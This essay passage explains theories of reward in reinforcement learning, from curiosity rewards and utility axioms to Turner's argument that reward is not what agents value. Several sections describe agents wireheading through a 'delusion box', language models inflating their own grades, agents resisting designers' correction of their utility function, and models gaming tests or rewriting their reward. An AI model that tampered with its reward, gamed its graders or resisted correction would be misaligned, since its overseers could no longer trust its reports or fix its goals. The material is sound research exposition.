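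The agent gave itself a curiosity reward whenever the light or the sound changed, in proportion to how badly it had predicted the change. With a multiplier of 1, if it predicted a 10 per cent chance that the light would come on and the light did, the reward was 0.9. After practice, when it predicted the light with 95 per cent confidence, the reward was only 0.05. So it worked on each skill until it could predict the results, then moved on to harder skills, which it built from the ones it already had. The researchers then added a reward for making the monkey cry out. Across 100 repetitions, agents with both rewards learned this task much faster than agents with only the new one.

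The light switch did the same thing on the last day as on the first, but its worth to the agent fell almost to nothing, so the reward clearly depended on what the agent knew. The experiment is weaker evidence that curiosity helps in general, because the researchers had decided in advance that light and sound were interesting, in a room where light and sound led to the monkey. Barto and Şimşek acknowledge that an intrinsic reward in effect changes the problem, and that an agent may follow its curiosity at the expense of its task. For example, a delivery robot that finds lifts surprising will deliver its parcels late until lifts stop surprising it. Barto and Şimşek suggest letting such rewards fade or limiting them to an early period of learning, similar to childhood.

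### The delusion box

An agent that makes its own reward doesn't just give itself the largest one possible, partly because computing a number is different from choosing it. The explorer's rule gives 0 for a familiar screen, and the explorer can't decide to get 1 for it, just as a hungry person can't decide to be full. But people can change how they feel by taking drugs, and a program with enough access to its own machinery might be able to change the inputs to its reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

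*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies idealised agents that choose the best possible actions given what they have observed, with no limit on computing power. Everything an agent observes passes through a device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The program can replace any observation with any other, but the box leaves observations unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

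One of the agents is a reinforcement learner whose reward, a number from 0 to 1, arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on P, the probability it gives to the box being real, and on r, the average reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume perfect rewards in a world without a box. The first figure is larger when

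P > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. An agent that earns more from honest work therefore needs to be surer, but Ring and Orseau assume that it can explore until it is sure enough.

This agent receives its reward from outside, so the argument is at least as much of a problem for the textbook view as for Goldberg's. Moving the reward function inside the agent doesn't solve the problem either. Another of Ring and Orseau's agents has a built-in goal and checks its own observations to see whether it has reached it. This agent also uses the box to show itself the observations that count as success. A fast player built like this could make the box display "Level complete" after one second. A third agent, which tries to predict its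 observations, programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it has invented. Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and the agents are far from anything an engineer could build. Still, the result shows that the other three agents go wrong because the number depends only on what reaches their senses, so an agent that controls its senses also controls the number.

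### Judging the change by present aims

Suppose the fast player is offered a pill that would make every run, however slow, feel like a record. They should take it if they only want that feeling, but refuse it if they want to finish quickly, because after taking it they would have no reason to hurry and their times would get worse.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved theorems about this idea in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, a program that plays chess by typing its moves finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it wins 60 per cent of its games, counts a win as 1 and anything else as 0, and discounts each later game by a factor of 0.9. Without the change, its future is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the change, it would have no reason to play well, so suppose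 it would win 1 game in 100.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. For such an agent, the change is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it types the command. They prove that permanently setting utility to the maximum is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent. An agent they call realistic foresees how the change would affect its play and judges the results by its current utility function. It still counts only actual wins, 1 in 100, so it values the change at 0.1 and goes on playing chess. They prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function, such as making its code run faster. An agent that doesn't foresee the effects at all is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident.

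An agent's wish to set its reward to the maximum comes from caring about the number its reward function will produce later, not from having a reward function of its own. The two are easy to confuse because they lead to the same actions until the agent gets the chance to change the function.

This doesn't yet deal with the delusion box, as Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote. Their realistic chess player won't rewrite its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chessboard program to make it report a win after every game. The player would then be applying its original utility function to false input.

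*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a way to close this gap. The agent should first use its observations and past actions to infer what the world is probably like, and then compute utility from that picture. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He wants the dogs to be well, not just to have the experience of seeing happy dogs, so he has a motive to avoid delusions about them. He can still watch a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his beliefs about the real world.

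Suppose the fast player works this way and has just entered a level. It thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it has already reached the exit. If the game displays "Level complete", the probability might rise to 99 per cent. But if the player has programmed the delusion box to display the message, the message is no evidence that it has finished, so the probability stays at 2 per cent. If finishing has a utility of 1 and not finishing has a utility of 0, the fake message is worth 0.02. The calculation works only because the player takes its own actions into account, which is why Hibbard insists that utility must depend on actions as well as observations.

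Hibbard shows this with two simple examples and says he has no proof for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe dogs, exits or human health in advance, well enough for the agent to recognise them in a world model it has not yet learned. If the description matches nothing, or matches the wrong thing, the agent fails in some other way. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short essay defending the same idea, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but points out that an agent without one would have simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

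The agents discussed so far look ahead and weigh the consequences of a change. A system that learns by trial and error may come to inflate its reward without doing either. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the training, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

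When Llama was rewarded with the grades it gave its own summaries, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. A model rewarded only for accuracy, with no grading step, reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Llama's average grade exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92, but this gap overstates the effect of the reward, because the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grades earned them nothing. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were favourable, where right answers are clear, the models were hardly overconfident unless the grades were their reward. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades.

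The grade was one of the model's own outputs, and training made whatever preceded a high reward more likely. The model never had to compare a future with good summaries to one with high grades, so its present aims could not have given it a reason to refuse. The reply to the delusion box therefore applies only to an agent that already has aims about the world and plans by them. It doesn't show that training on a reward the agent controls will produce such an agent.

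An agent that does plan in this way also resists correction by its designers. The realistic chess player refuses to replace its utility function because the replacement would lead to worse results as measured by the current one. It has the same reason to refuse a replacement from its designers, even if they have noticed that they wrote the original badly. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their own solution. They add that if the designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned more, a realistic agent would have an incentive to turn itself into one that had stopped learning.

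## The view that reward writes down someone's preferences

When designers notice that they gave a chess program the wrong utility function, they are presumably comparing it with what they wanted the program to do. The decision-theoretic view of reward starts from this comparison. On this view, a reward function records someone's preferences among courses of events, and it is a bad record if it leads an agent to rank them differently than that person does.

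Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to turn preferences into utilities, but Anna was choosing among single prizes, while a reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward at every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that researchers commonly assumed the standard model could represent any human preferences, though nobody had derived it directly from conditions on rational preference. Later papers have worked out those conditions.

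### From utilities to rewards

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts with preferences over histories. A history is a sequence of observations, each followed by the action the agent takes in response. If someone's preferences among lotteries over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h).

A reward follows immediately. When event t happens after history h, let the reward be the change in utility:

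r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t means h followed by t. If we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and add up the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history. For example, suppose the explorer in the video game measures utility by the number of different screens seen. On a visit to a cave, a bridge and then the cave again, the utility goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 2, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0.

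Any goal that satisfies the four axioms therefore amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues call this version of the reward hypothesis trivial, because it lets the reward depend on everything that has happened, and a real agent can't remember an unlimited past. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest event, so the harder problem is finding which preferences a Markov reward can represent.

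### A walk along a cliff

The usual formula for the return also applies the same discount factor to every step. Pitis gives an example of preferences that this formula can't represent. An agent walks along the side of a cliff for ever, on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level at any time but can't climb back up. The walker's preferences give these utilities:

| Route | Utility |
| --- | --- |
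| Low path for ever | 100 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| High path for ever | 50 |
| From the middle path, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

These preferences don't look irrational, but rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 can't record them. The walker values one step on the middle path followed by a route worth 80 at 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. In the same way, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and staying on the high path is worth −30. The walker valued these routes at 0 and 50, so both numbers are wrong and the middle path now ranks above the high one. Pitis proves that the same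 reversal happens with every fixed discount factor below 1.

A reward does fit these preferences if the discount can vary from step to step. We can give each step on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and each step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875. One step on the high path before a route worth 70 then comes to 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying there for ever comes to 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, as required. Pitis's axioms even allow a discount above 1 at some steps, as long as the future matters less and less in the long run.

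Pitis proves that for any fixed discount, some reward function preserves the best policy and its value. But that reward function can mislead an agent that falls short of the best policy. Suppose the walker starts on the high path and can manage only one jump. With the fixed discount, jumping to the middle path and staying there is worth −20 and staying on the high path is worth −30, so the agent jumps. By the original preferences, it has given up a route worth 50 for one worth about 0. Real agents seldom find the best policy, so this seems a serious fault in a record of preferences.

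### A rich starter

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, get a similar result from one extra axiom they call memorylessness. It requires that an agent's ranking of possible futures from its present state not depend on how it reached that state. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the usual four axioms exactly when each step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it.

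Suppose a diner's rewards are 3 for terrine and 2 for soup as starters, and 6 for steak and 5 for pasta as main courses. The terrine is so rich that it halves the enjoyment of whatever comes next, so its multiplier is 0.5, while the soup's is 1. Terrine and steak total 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, and soup and pasta total 2 + 5 = 7. The diner therefore prefers the meal of soup and pasta, despite liking terrine better than soup and steak better than pasta. This is compatible with memorylessness, because the diner prefers steak to pasta after either starter. If the present state includes only the fact that the main course is next, a diner who wants steak after soup but pasta after terrine would violate memorylessness.

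Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a sum of rewards with no multipliers. Under additivity, the better starter followed by the better main course always makes the better meal. A still stronger axiom applies when only the result matters, as in freestyle swimming but not in diving, where judges score how the diver enters the water. Under this axiom, each state has a number called its potential, and the utility of a history is the potential of its last state minus that of its first.

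### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues cover both memorylessness and additivity with a single, more general axiom, temporal γ-indifference. They also drop the assumption that the agent can see the full state of the world. Under this axiom, putting an event t in front of two histories, A and B, should shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

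A preference has no size that we can measure directly, so the axiom has to express this by comparing lotteries. For all A and B, the person must be indifferent between these two:

- t and then A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t and then B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Suppose t is an hour in a queue, A is Anna's concert ticket, with a utility of 1, and B is her book, with a utility of 0.6. If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. In the first, she either queues for the ticket or gets the book at once. In the second, she either queues for the book or gets the ticket at once. She is equally likely to queue in both, so her dislike of queueing cancels out, and the axiom requires her to be indifferent to which prize is delayed. If she would rather wait for the book than for the ticket, her γ(t) is below 1. If it is 0.9, she is indifferent between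 the lotteries when the chance of queueing in each is 10 in 19.

From here the proof takes only a few lines. Let A be any history h and let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. The two lotteries are equally good, so their expected utilities are equal:

u(t·h)/(1 + γ(t)) = u(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1 + γ(t)).

If we multiply through by 1 + γ(t) and write r(t) for u(t), we get

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

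This is the ordinary return, except that each event has its own discount. A Markov reward with such discounts can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean.

To see how choices determine the numbers, suppose only two events are possible, a swim (a) and a walk (b). We choose the unit by setting r(a) = 1. If a walk for certain is as good as an even chance of a swim or nothing, then r(b) = 0.5. Now suppose a 50 per cent chance of a walk followed by a swim is as good as a 70 per cent chance of a swim, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Then 0.5 × u(b then a) = 0.7, so u(b then a) = 1.4. The theorem gives 1.4 = 0.5 + γ(b) × 1, so γ(b) = 0.9.

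One more question of this kind, about what follows a swim, gives γ(a). The formula then gives a utility for each of the 2,046 possible histories of one to ten events, without further questions. For example, two walks in a row have a utility of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so this person should find them as good as a 95 per cent chance of a swim. If the second walk is boring and the person values the pair at only 0.7, the axiom fails and no Markov reward over these two events can represent the person's preferences. Bowling and colleagues give a similar algorithm, which searches for the probabilities at which a person has no preference.

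The unit was arbitrary, but the zero had to be the value of the history in which nothing happens. The person's preferences determine the discount, so the engineer isn't free to choose it. A discount of 1 throughout gives a plain total, a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode.

People often break the axiom. In an example that Bowling and colleagues mention, someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but on the hundredth day prefers $100 right away to $110 the next day. Adding a hundred days of waiting to both options reverses the ranking, whereas a discount can only shrink the difference between them. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing having a goal from how people behave in pursuing it. That is fair, but their theorem then applies to goals that someone has already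 made consistent, and it doesn't provide a way to make them so.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues approached the problem through behaviour. In their thought experiment, Alice has to find a Markov reward that makes Bob, a learning agent who does whatever brings the highest return, carry out a task she has in mind. She can define the task by dividing Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, in which case the reward succeeds if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no such reward exists, and they give two kinds of counterexample.

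One kind involves two states and two actions, where Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. Suppose Bob is a night watchman who checks one door at midnight and one at four o'clock, and his state consists only of the time. Alice wants him to check both the north door and the south door, in either order. No reward can express this preference. North-then-south beats north-then-north only if checking the south door at four brings more reward than checking the north door, but south-then-north beats south-then-south only if it brings less.

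For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction". *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal ones under some Markov reward. There must be a list of permitted actions for each state such that a policy is acceptable exactly when it uses only permitted actions. If a policy that always goes north is acceptable and so is one that always goes east, both actions are permitted everywhere, so a policy that zigzags is acceptable too. Nor can a reward make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, since always playing rock would bring the same return. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for sets of acceptable policies more generally.

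Alice can sometimes succeed by asking for less. If she only wants Bob to check the north door at least once, she can give him a reward of 1 each time he checks it. The three acceptable patrols then earn 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one earns 0. But if she insists that the three acceptable patrols be equally good, she fails again, because any reward that gives them equal returns gives the unacceptable one the same return.

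The other kind of counterexample concerns situations that never arise. Suppose Bob's policy keeps him on the ground floor, and Alice also wants him to be someone who would turn left if he were in the basement. A policy that differs only in turning right there produces the same events, so it gets the same return under any reward.

The two examples fail for different reasons in Bowling and colleagues' account. The basement example violates one of their assumptions, that we prefer one policy to another only if, from some point on, we prefer the histories it produces. Under this assumption, two policies that produce identical histories must be equally good. This is mostly reasonable, but people also care about what someone would have done. An employer may prefer a watchman who would refuse a bribe to one who would take it, even if nobody ever offers one. Usually the employer isn't sure that nobody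 will, so the two watchmen produce different distributions of histories and their expected rewards can differ.

Alice's preferences about the two doors violate temporal γ-indifference. If Bob checks the north door at midnight, she prefers that he check the south door at four, and if he checks the south door first, she prefers the north. Wanting both doors checked is not irrational, so the axiom isn't a standard of rationality in the way people take transitivity to be. The problem is that the state omits which door Bob checked at midnight. If the state includes this, Alice can give him a reward of 1 at four for checking the other door. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolves the counterexample by constructing a richer state of this kind.

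Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Given a finite environment, a fast algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know where Bob will work before she can use a reward to tell him what she wants.

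Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as behaviour. If Alice already knows which policies are acceptable, Bob has little left to work out, and intelligence ought to involve more than carrying out a policy someone else has chosen. They therefore define goals over histories, without mentioning any environment. This seems closer to what people usually mean by a goal, since Alice cares about the doors and leaves the route to Bob.

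### Whose preferences?

The derivation works for anyone's preferences, and Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. Goals are subjective if the preferences are over the agent's own observations and actions. The agent can then compute the reward from what it experiences, much as the explorer does. Goals are objective if the preferences belong to a designer and concern what the designer observes. "Objective" here means only that the preferences come from outside the agent, not that the world determines the goal.

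A designer may see more than the agent. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might learn of a damaged parcel from a customer's complaint that never reaches the robot. The theorem still applies, with the designer's observations in place of the agent's, and the designer sends the resulting number to the robot. In Bowling and colleagues' version, the designer also applies the discounts before sending the rewards, so the agent only has to add them up. For a walk and then a swim, the agent would receive 0.5 and then 0.9, for a total of 1.4, and for a swim alone it would receive 1.

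The textbook and Goldberg can both be right about where the reward comes from, because it comes from outside the agent when the goal is objective, and the agent can compute it when the goal is subjective. In both cases, what the reward ought to be depends on whose preferences it records, not on where it is computed.

The delusion box trick can still work in the objective case, because the preferences are over the designer's observations. For example, a perfect photograph of a parcel in front of the door camera would count as a delivery. Bowling and colleagues discuss a special case in which the designer can see the states of the world directly, but most designers can't.

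### What a reward of 7 means

In *Expressivity*, Alice used reward to tell Bob what to do. Abel and Ho (2026) develop this into a general account in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, using a distinction from linguistics. Syntax is the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, and semantics is what it means. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. Abel and Ho think rewards belong to syntax. A reward of 7 has meaning only when we connect it to something else, such as someone's preferences over ways of behaving.

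A reward of 7 is bad if every other option brings 70, but makes no difference to the choice if every other option also brings 7. A whole sequence of rewards is also ambiguous until we know how to combine them. The delivery robot's rewards, for example, favoured the ramp at one discount factor and the locker at another. Two reward functions can also differ in every number and mean the same thing, as when one is double the other.

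Even if rewards get all their meaning from preferences over behaviour, Abel and Ho argue that they are useful to an agent, partly because it can combine goals but not behaviours. They imagine a rat that knows how to collect a large cheese and a small blue one, and also how to collect the large cheese and a small pink one. The best routes for these may bend in opposite directions around the direct line to the large cheese, so a rat that averages them may walk straight to it and miss both small ones. If the rat combines the goals before planning, it can collect all three.

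Preferences over behaviour are one possible meaning for a reward, and Abel and Ho expect there to be others. Their account also leaves out most of what a reward does during learning. Abel and colleagues had noted that reward serves two purposes, to define a task and to help the agent learn it. Two reward functions with the same meaning may differ greatly in how they help the agent learn.

### Choice and memory

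Two papers from 2026 change what such a record has to contain. The first deals with agents that deliberately choose at random. Many reinforcement learning algorithms pick action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the expected return after a and β controls how strongly the choice is weighted towards better actions. They also add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the actions. With β = 1 and two actions worth 10 each, the situation is worth 10 + log 2, or about 10.69. By the independence axiom, a coin toss between two things worth 10 is worth exactly 10, so the bonus seems irrational.

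Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, removes the conflict by separating chance from choice. Independence applies when the world determines a random outcome. When the agent chooses, it could still change its mind, and the bonus is the value of being able to choose. For these choices, Pitis replaces independence with other conditions, chiefly two. The relative odds of two actions must not depend on what else is available, and how often the agent picks an action must depend only on how much value it would lose if that action were removed. Together with conditions that favour better options, these lead to exactly the formula above. Pitis calls the condition on lost value a strong assumption on which much of the result depends.

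On this account, the agent values freedom of choice as well as outcomes, so two histories with the same events can differ in worth to it depending on whether it chose those events or had them imposed. Pitis treats whether to build such an agent as a design decision. The size of the rewards now matters too. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, an agent with β = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, it picks the better one more than 99.9 per cent of the time, unless the designer also divides β by 10.

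The formula gives awkward results when some options are near-copies. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of the same answer. The model gives that answer about 91 per cent of the time and the only real alternative 9 per cent. The paraphrases also raise the bonus from log 2 to log 11, although a choice between ten wordings of one answer is hardly worth anything. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions in such cases.

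The second paper, Haskell's (2026) *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, returns to the problem of the watchman and the explorer, whose preferences depend on the past. It shows how to find the smallest memory that such preferences require in problems with a fixed end. We can merge two histories if they lead to the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan comes next, and both conditions still hold after any further step. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions on the preferences, the memory left after all such mergers is enough to evaluate plans one step at a time, and that no coarser memory is enough.

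Under this rule, the watchman's state includes which door he checked at midnight but not whether he whistled on the way. The explorer's state includes the set of screens visited but not their order. This is much less to track than the full history, but a level with 20 screens still has more than a million possible sets. The preferences determine what to add to the state, so an engineer doesn't have to guess.

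Haskell's result doesn't always reduce to a sum of rewards. At each step, one function combines current consumption with the future, and another reduces an uncertain future to a single value. Both can depend on the memory, so a person may become more cautious after losing money, or enjoy a good meal less after getting used to good meals. To record such a person's preferences, we would have to write down both functions and the memory, and a list of rewards might not be enough.

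## The view that reward trains an agent without being what it values

A designer can write a reward function that perfectly captures their preferences, train an agent on it, and still end up with an agent that pursues something else. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Vladimir Mikulik (2019) explains this by distinguishing what a thing has been optimised for from what it is trying to achieve. Manufacturers optimise bottle caps, for example, but the caps aren't trying to achieve anything. Evolution selected people for replicating, but people mostly care about related things, such as starting a family or leaving a legacy. Mikulik remarks that many more people would donate sperm and eggs if they cared about replication itself.

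The essay's main example is a program that learns to solve mazes. It gets a reward for reaching the exit door, which is always red. The designers stop the training and move the program to new mazes, where the exit doors are blue and red objects are scattered around. The program might go to the blue doors, or it might get confused and walk into walls. But it might instead find a red object in every maze, quickly and reliably, and ignore the exits. We would then say that its goal was to reach red things, although every reward it received was for reaching a door. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" bring the same rewards in training, so we can't tell from the rewards which goal the program has learned.

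The maze is a thought experiment, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a real program from 2022 that received rewards for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove how the agents' goals carried over, which suggests that a bright colour could easily influence the maze program more than whether something is a door.

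### What one reward does to a policy

Suppose the maze program reaches a junction where it can go left or right. A simple policy-gradient algorithm, one that adjusts the policy directly after each reward, keeps a score for each action. The probability of going left is

P(left) = e^(score of left) / (e^(score of left) + e^(score of right)),

so equal scores mean even odds. If the program goes left and the reward is R, the training rule makes two changes:

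- the score of left rises by α × R × (1 − P(left))
- the score of right falls by α × R × P(right)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the changes. If the agent is equally likely to go left or right and α is 0.1, a reward of 1 for going left raises the score of left by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lowers the score of right by the same amount. The probability of going left next time rises from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. A reward of 2 changes each score by 0.1 and raises the probability to about 55 per cent. A reward of 0 leaves the scores and the probability unchanged.

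The reward only multiplies the size of the change to the scores. A reward of 2 at a learning rate of 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 at a learning rate of 0.2. The program chooses before the reward arrives, and the reward then goes to the training rule, which alters the scores. The policy never has to observe, store or represent the reward.

Mikulik concludes that reward can't be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That reason seems weak, since people pursue many things they have no direct access to, such as the good opinion of their great-grandchildren. A policy could likewise come to represent reward and act on that representation, and the mechanism shows only that a policy doesn't have to do this.

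The updates do, however, tend to make the more rewarding action more common. Suppose left brings a reward of 2 and right brings 1. Half the time the program goes left, and the score of left rises by 0.1. The other half it goes right, and the score of left falls by 0.05. On average, the score of left rises by 0.025. It is therefore fair to say that the training algorithm maximises expected reward. Whether the resulting policy also does so is a separate question, and people who talk about what "the agent" maximises often confuse the two.

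### Who would press the button?

Alex Turner took the idea further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the behaviour, such as a rule for grabbing rubbish when it comes into view. Turner doesn't think we should expect the robot to seize the button, even after it learns that the button produces its rewards. Pressing the button would mainly train the robot to press it again, and nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about tidying, it has the same reason to leave the button alone as the chess program had to keep its utility function.

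He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He claims that reinforcement learning won't generally produce agents like this. He also claims that a reward function is a schedule for strengthening some habits and weakening others, not a kind of utility function.

The second claim and Bowling and colleagues' theorem are mostly about different things, though the claim sounds like a rejection of the theorem. The theorem gives the conditions under which rewards can record someone's preferences, whereas Turner describes what rewards do to a network. A designer who gives the robot a small reward for walking towards the bin does so because it helps the robot learn, and probably doesn't care about the walking itself. It would be a mistake to read these rewards as a list of what the designer wants,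 and a worse one to read them as a list of what the robot wants.

Selecting agents for high reward also selects for whatever always accompanies reward in training. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, an agent that wants rubbish in bins does as well as one that wants reward. Training can therefore favour agents that get high rewards without favouring agents that try to get them. Turner argues that if selection for reward had to produce agents that seek reward, evolution would have produced creatures whose aim is to spread their genes.

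Turner does describe a way for an agent to come to value reward. Suppose two people eat pizza with friends. One went because the friends are good company and the shop is nearby, and the other went because he was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, only the second person is learning to act for the sake of reward. In a footnote, Turner adds that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is awkward for his argument, because human beings are his main example of learners who care about things other than reward. He accepts that some people value reward strongly, and he expects intelligent agents to value it weakly, as a secondary aim.

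### Agents that plan, and models that have read about reward

One complaint about Turner's essay was that it generalised from one family of algorithms. A question posted in response, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

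The delivery robot compared the ramp, worth 3.86, with the locker, worth 2, by calculating the expected return of each. Suppose the reward for handing over a parcel drops from 10 to 5. The ramp is now worth −1 + 0.81 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.43, so a robot that plans this way and knows about the change goes to the locker on its next trip. A robot that learned to climb the ramp through policy-gradient updates keeps climbing it until enough new rewards have changed its scores. The planning robot does maximise expected reward, and it has to represent the reward function to do so.

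Turner partly anticipated this. He describes value iteration, an algorithm that spreads the value of a distant reward backwards until every state reflects it, much as we worked backwards from the door to the ramp. An agent that ran it fully would cross the world to take a drug if the drug brought enough reward. He also grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would maximise reward because it is designed to. He dismisses both as unrealistic, because a real agent can't try everything and won't try things it has reason to avoid.

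That doesn't cover agents that plan with a limited model of the world, and in September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", where agents adjust their policy directly and don't use a model of the world to look ahead. A November 2022 edit had already corrected the description of the mechanism. The essay originally said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, which isn't true in general even of policy gradients. It now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* calls Turner's two claims true and important but also suggests narrowing them.

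Planning with a reward function is different from valuing the reward signal. The planning robot may apply its reward function to the deliveries it predicts, and then a fake delivery is worth nothing to it. Or it may try to predict the signal itself, and then something like the delusion box would be useful to it.

Turner made his most important change in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), which withdraws an earlier argument that depended partly on timing. He had argued that a new agent doesn't know what reward is, so training must first build other motives, and those will already control its behavior by the time it learns about reward. Children, in roughly the same way, love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. He dropped the argument because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before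 its own reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore reason about reward from the first update, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one without some further push, and this prediction is much easier to test than the original essay was. A trained system would prove him wrong if it chose reward without the task over the task without reward in more than 70 per cent of cases, in a variety of settings, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

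### Gaming a score and seeking one

AI systems often get high scores in ways their designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. This doesn't prove that they want reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking with four cases. The boat that drove in circles to score points was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model that could write code to pass the tests without solving the problem, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. A model that decides the trick will work and uses it is doing both, and one that just solves the problem is doing neither.

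A model that reasons about the grader but holds back is the hardest to detect, because its code looks like that of a model that never reasoned about the grader.

Turner makes a similar distinction between finding an unintended solution, such as typing in the answers the tests expect, and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly everything seen so far is the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and Turner reports that it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against one blatant form of reward optimization, but a model could also seek reward by guessing what its grader likes, without changing any code.

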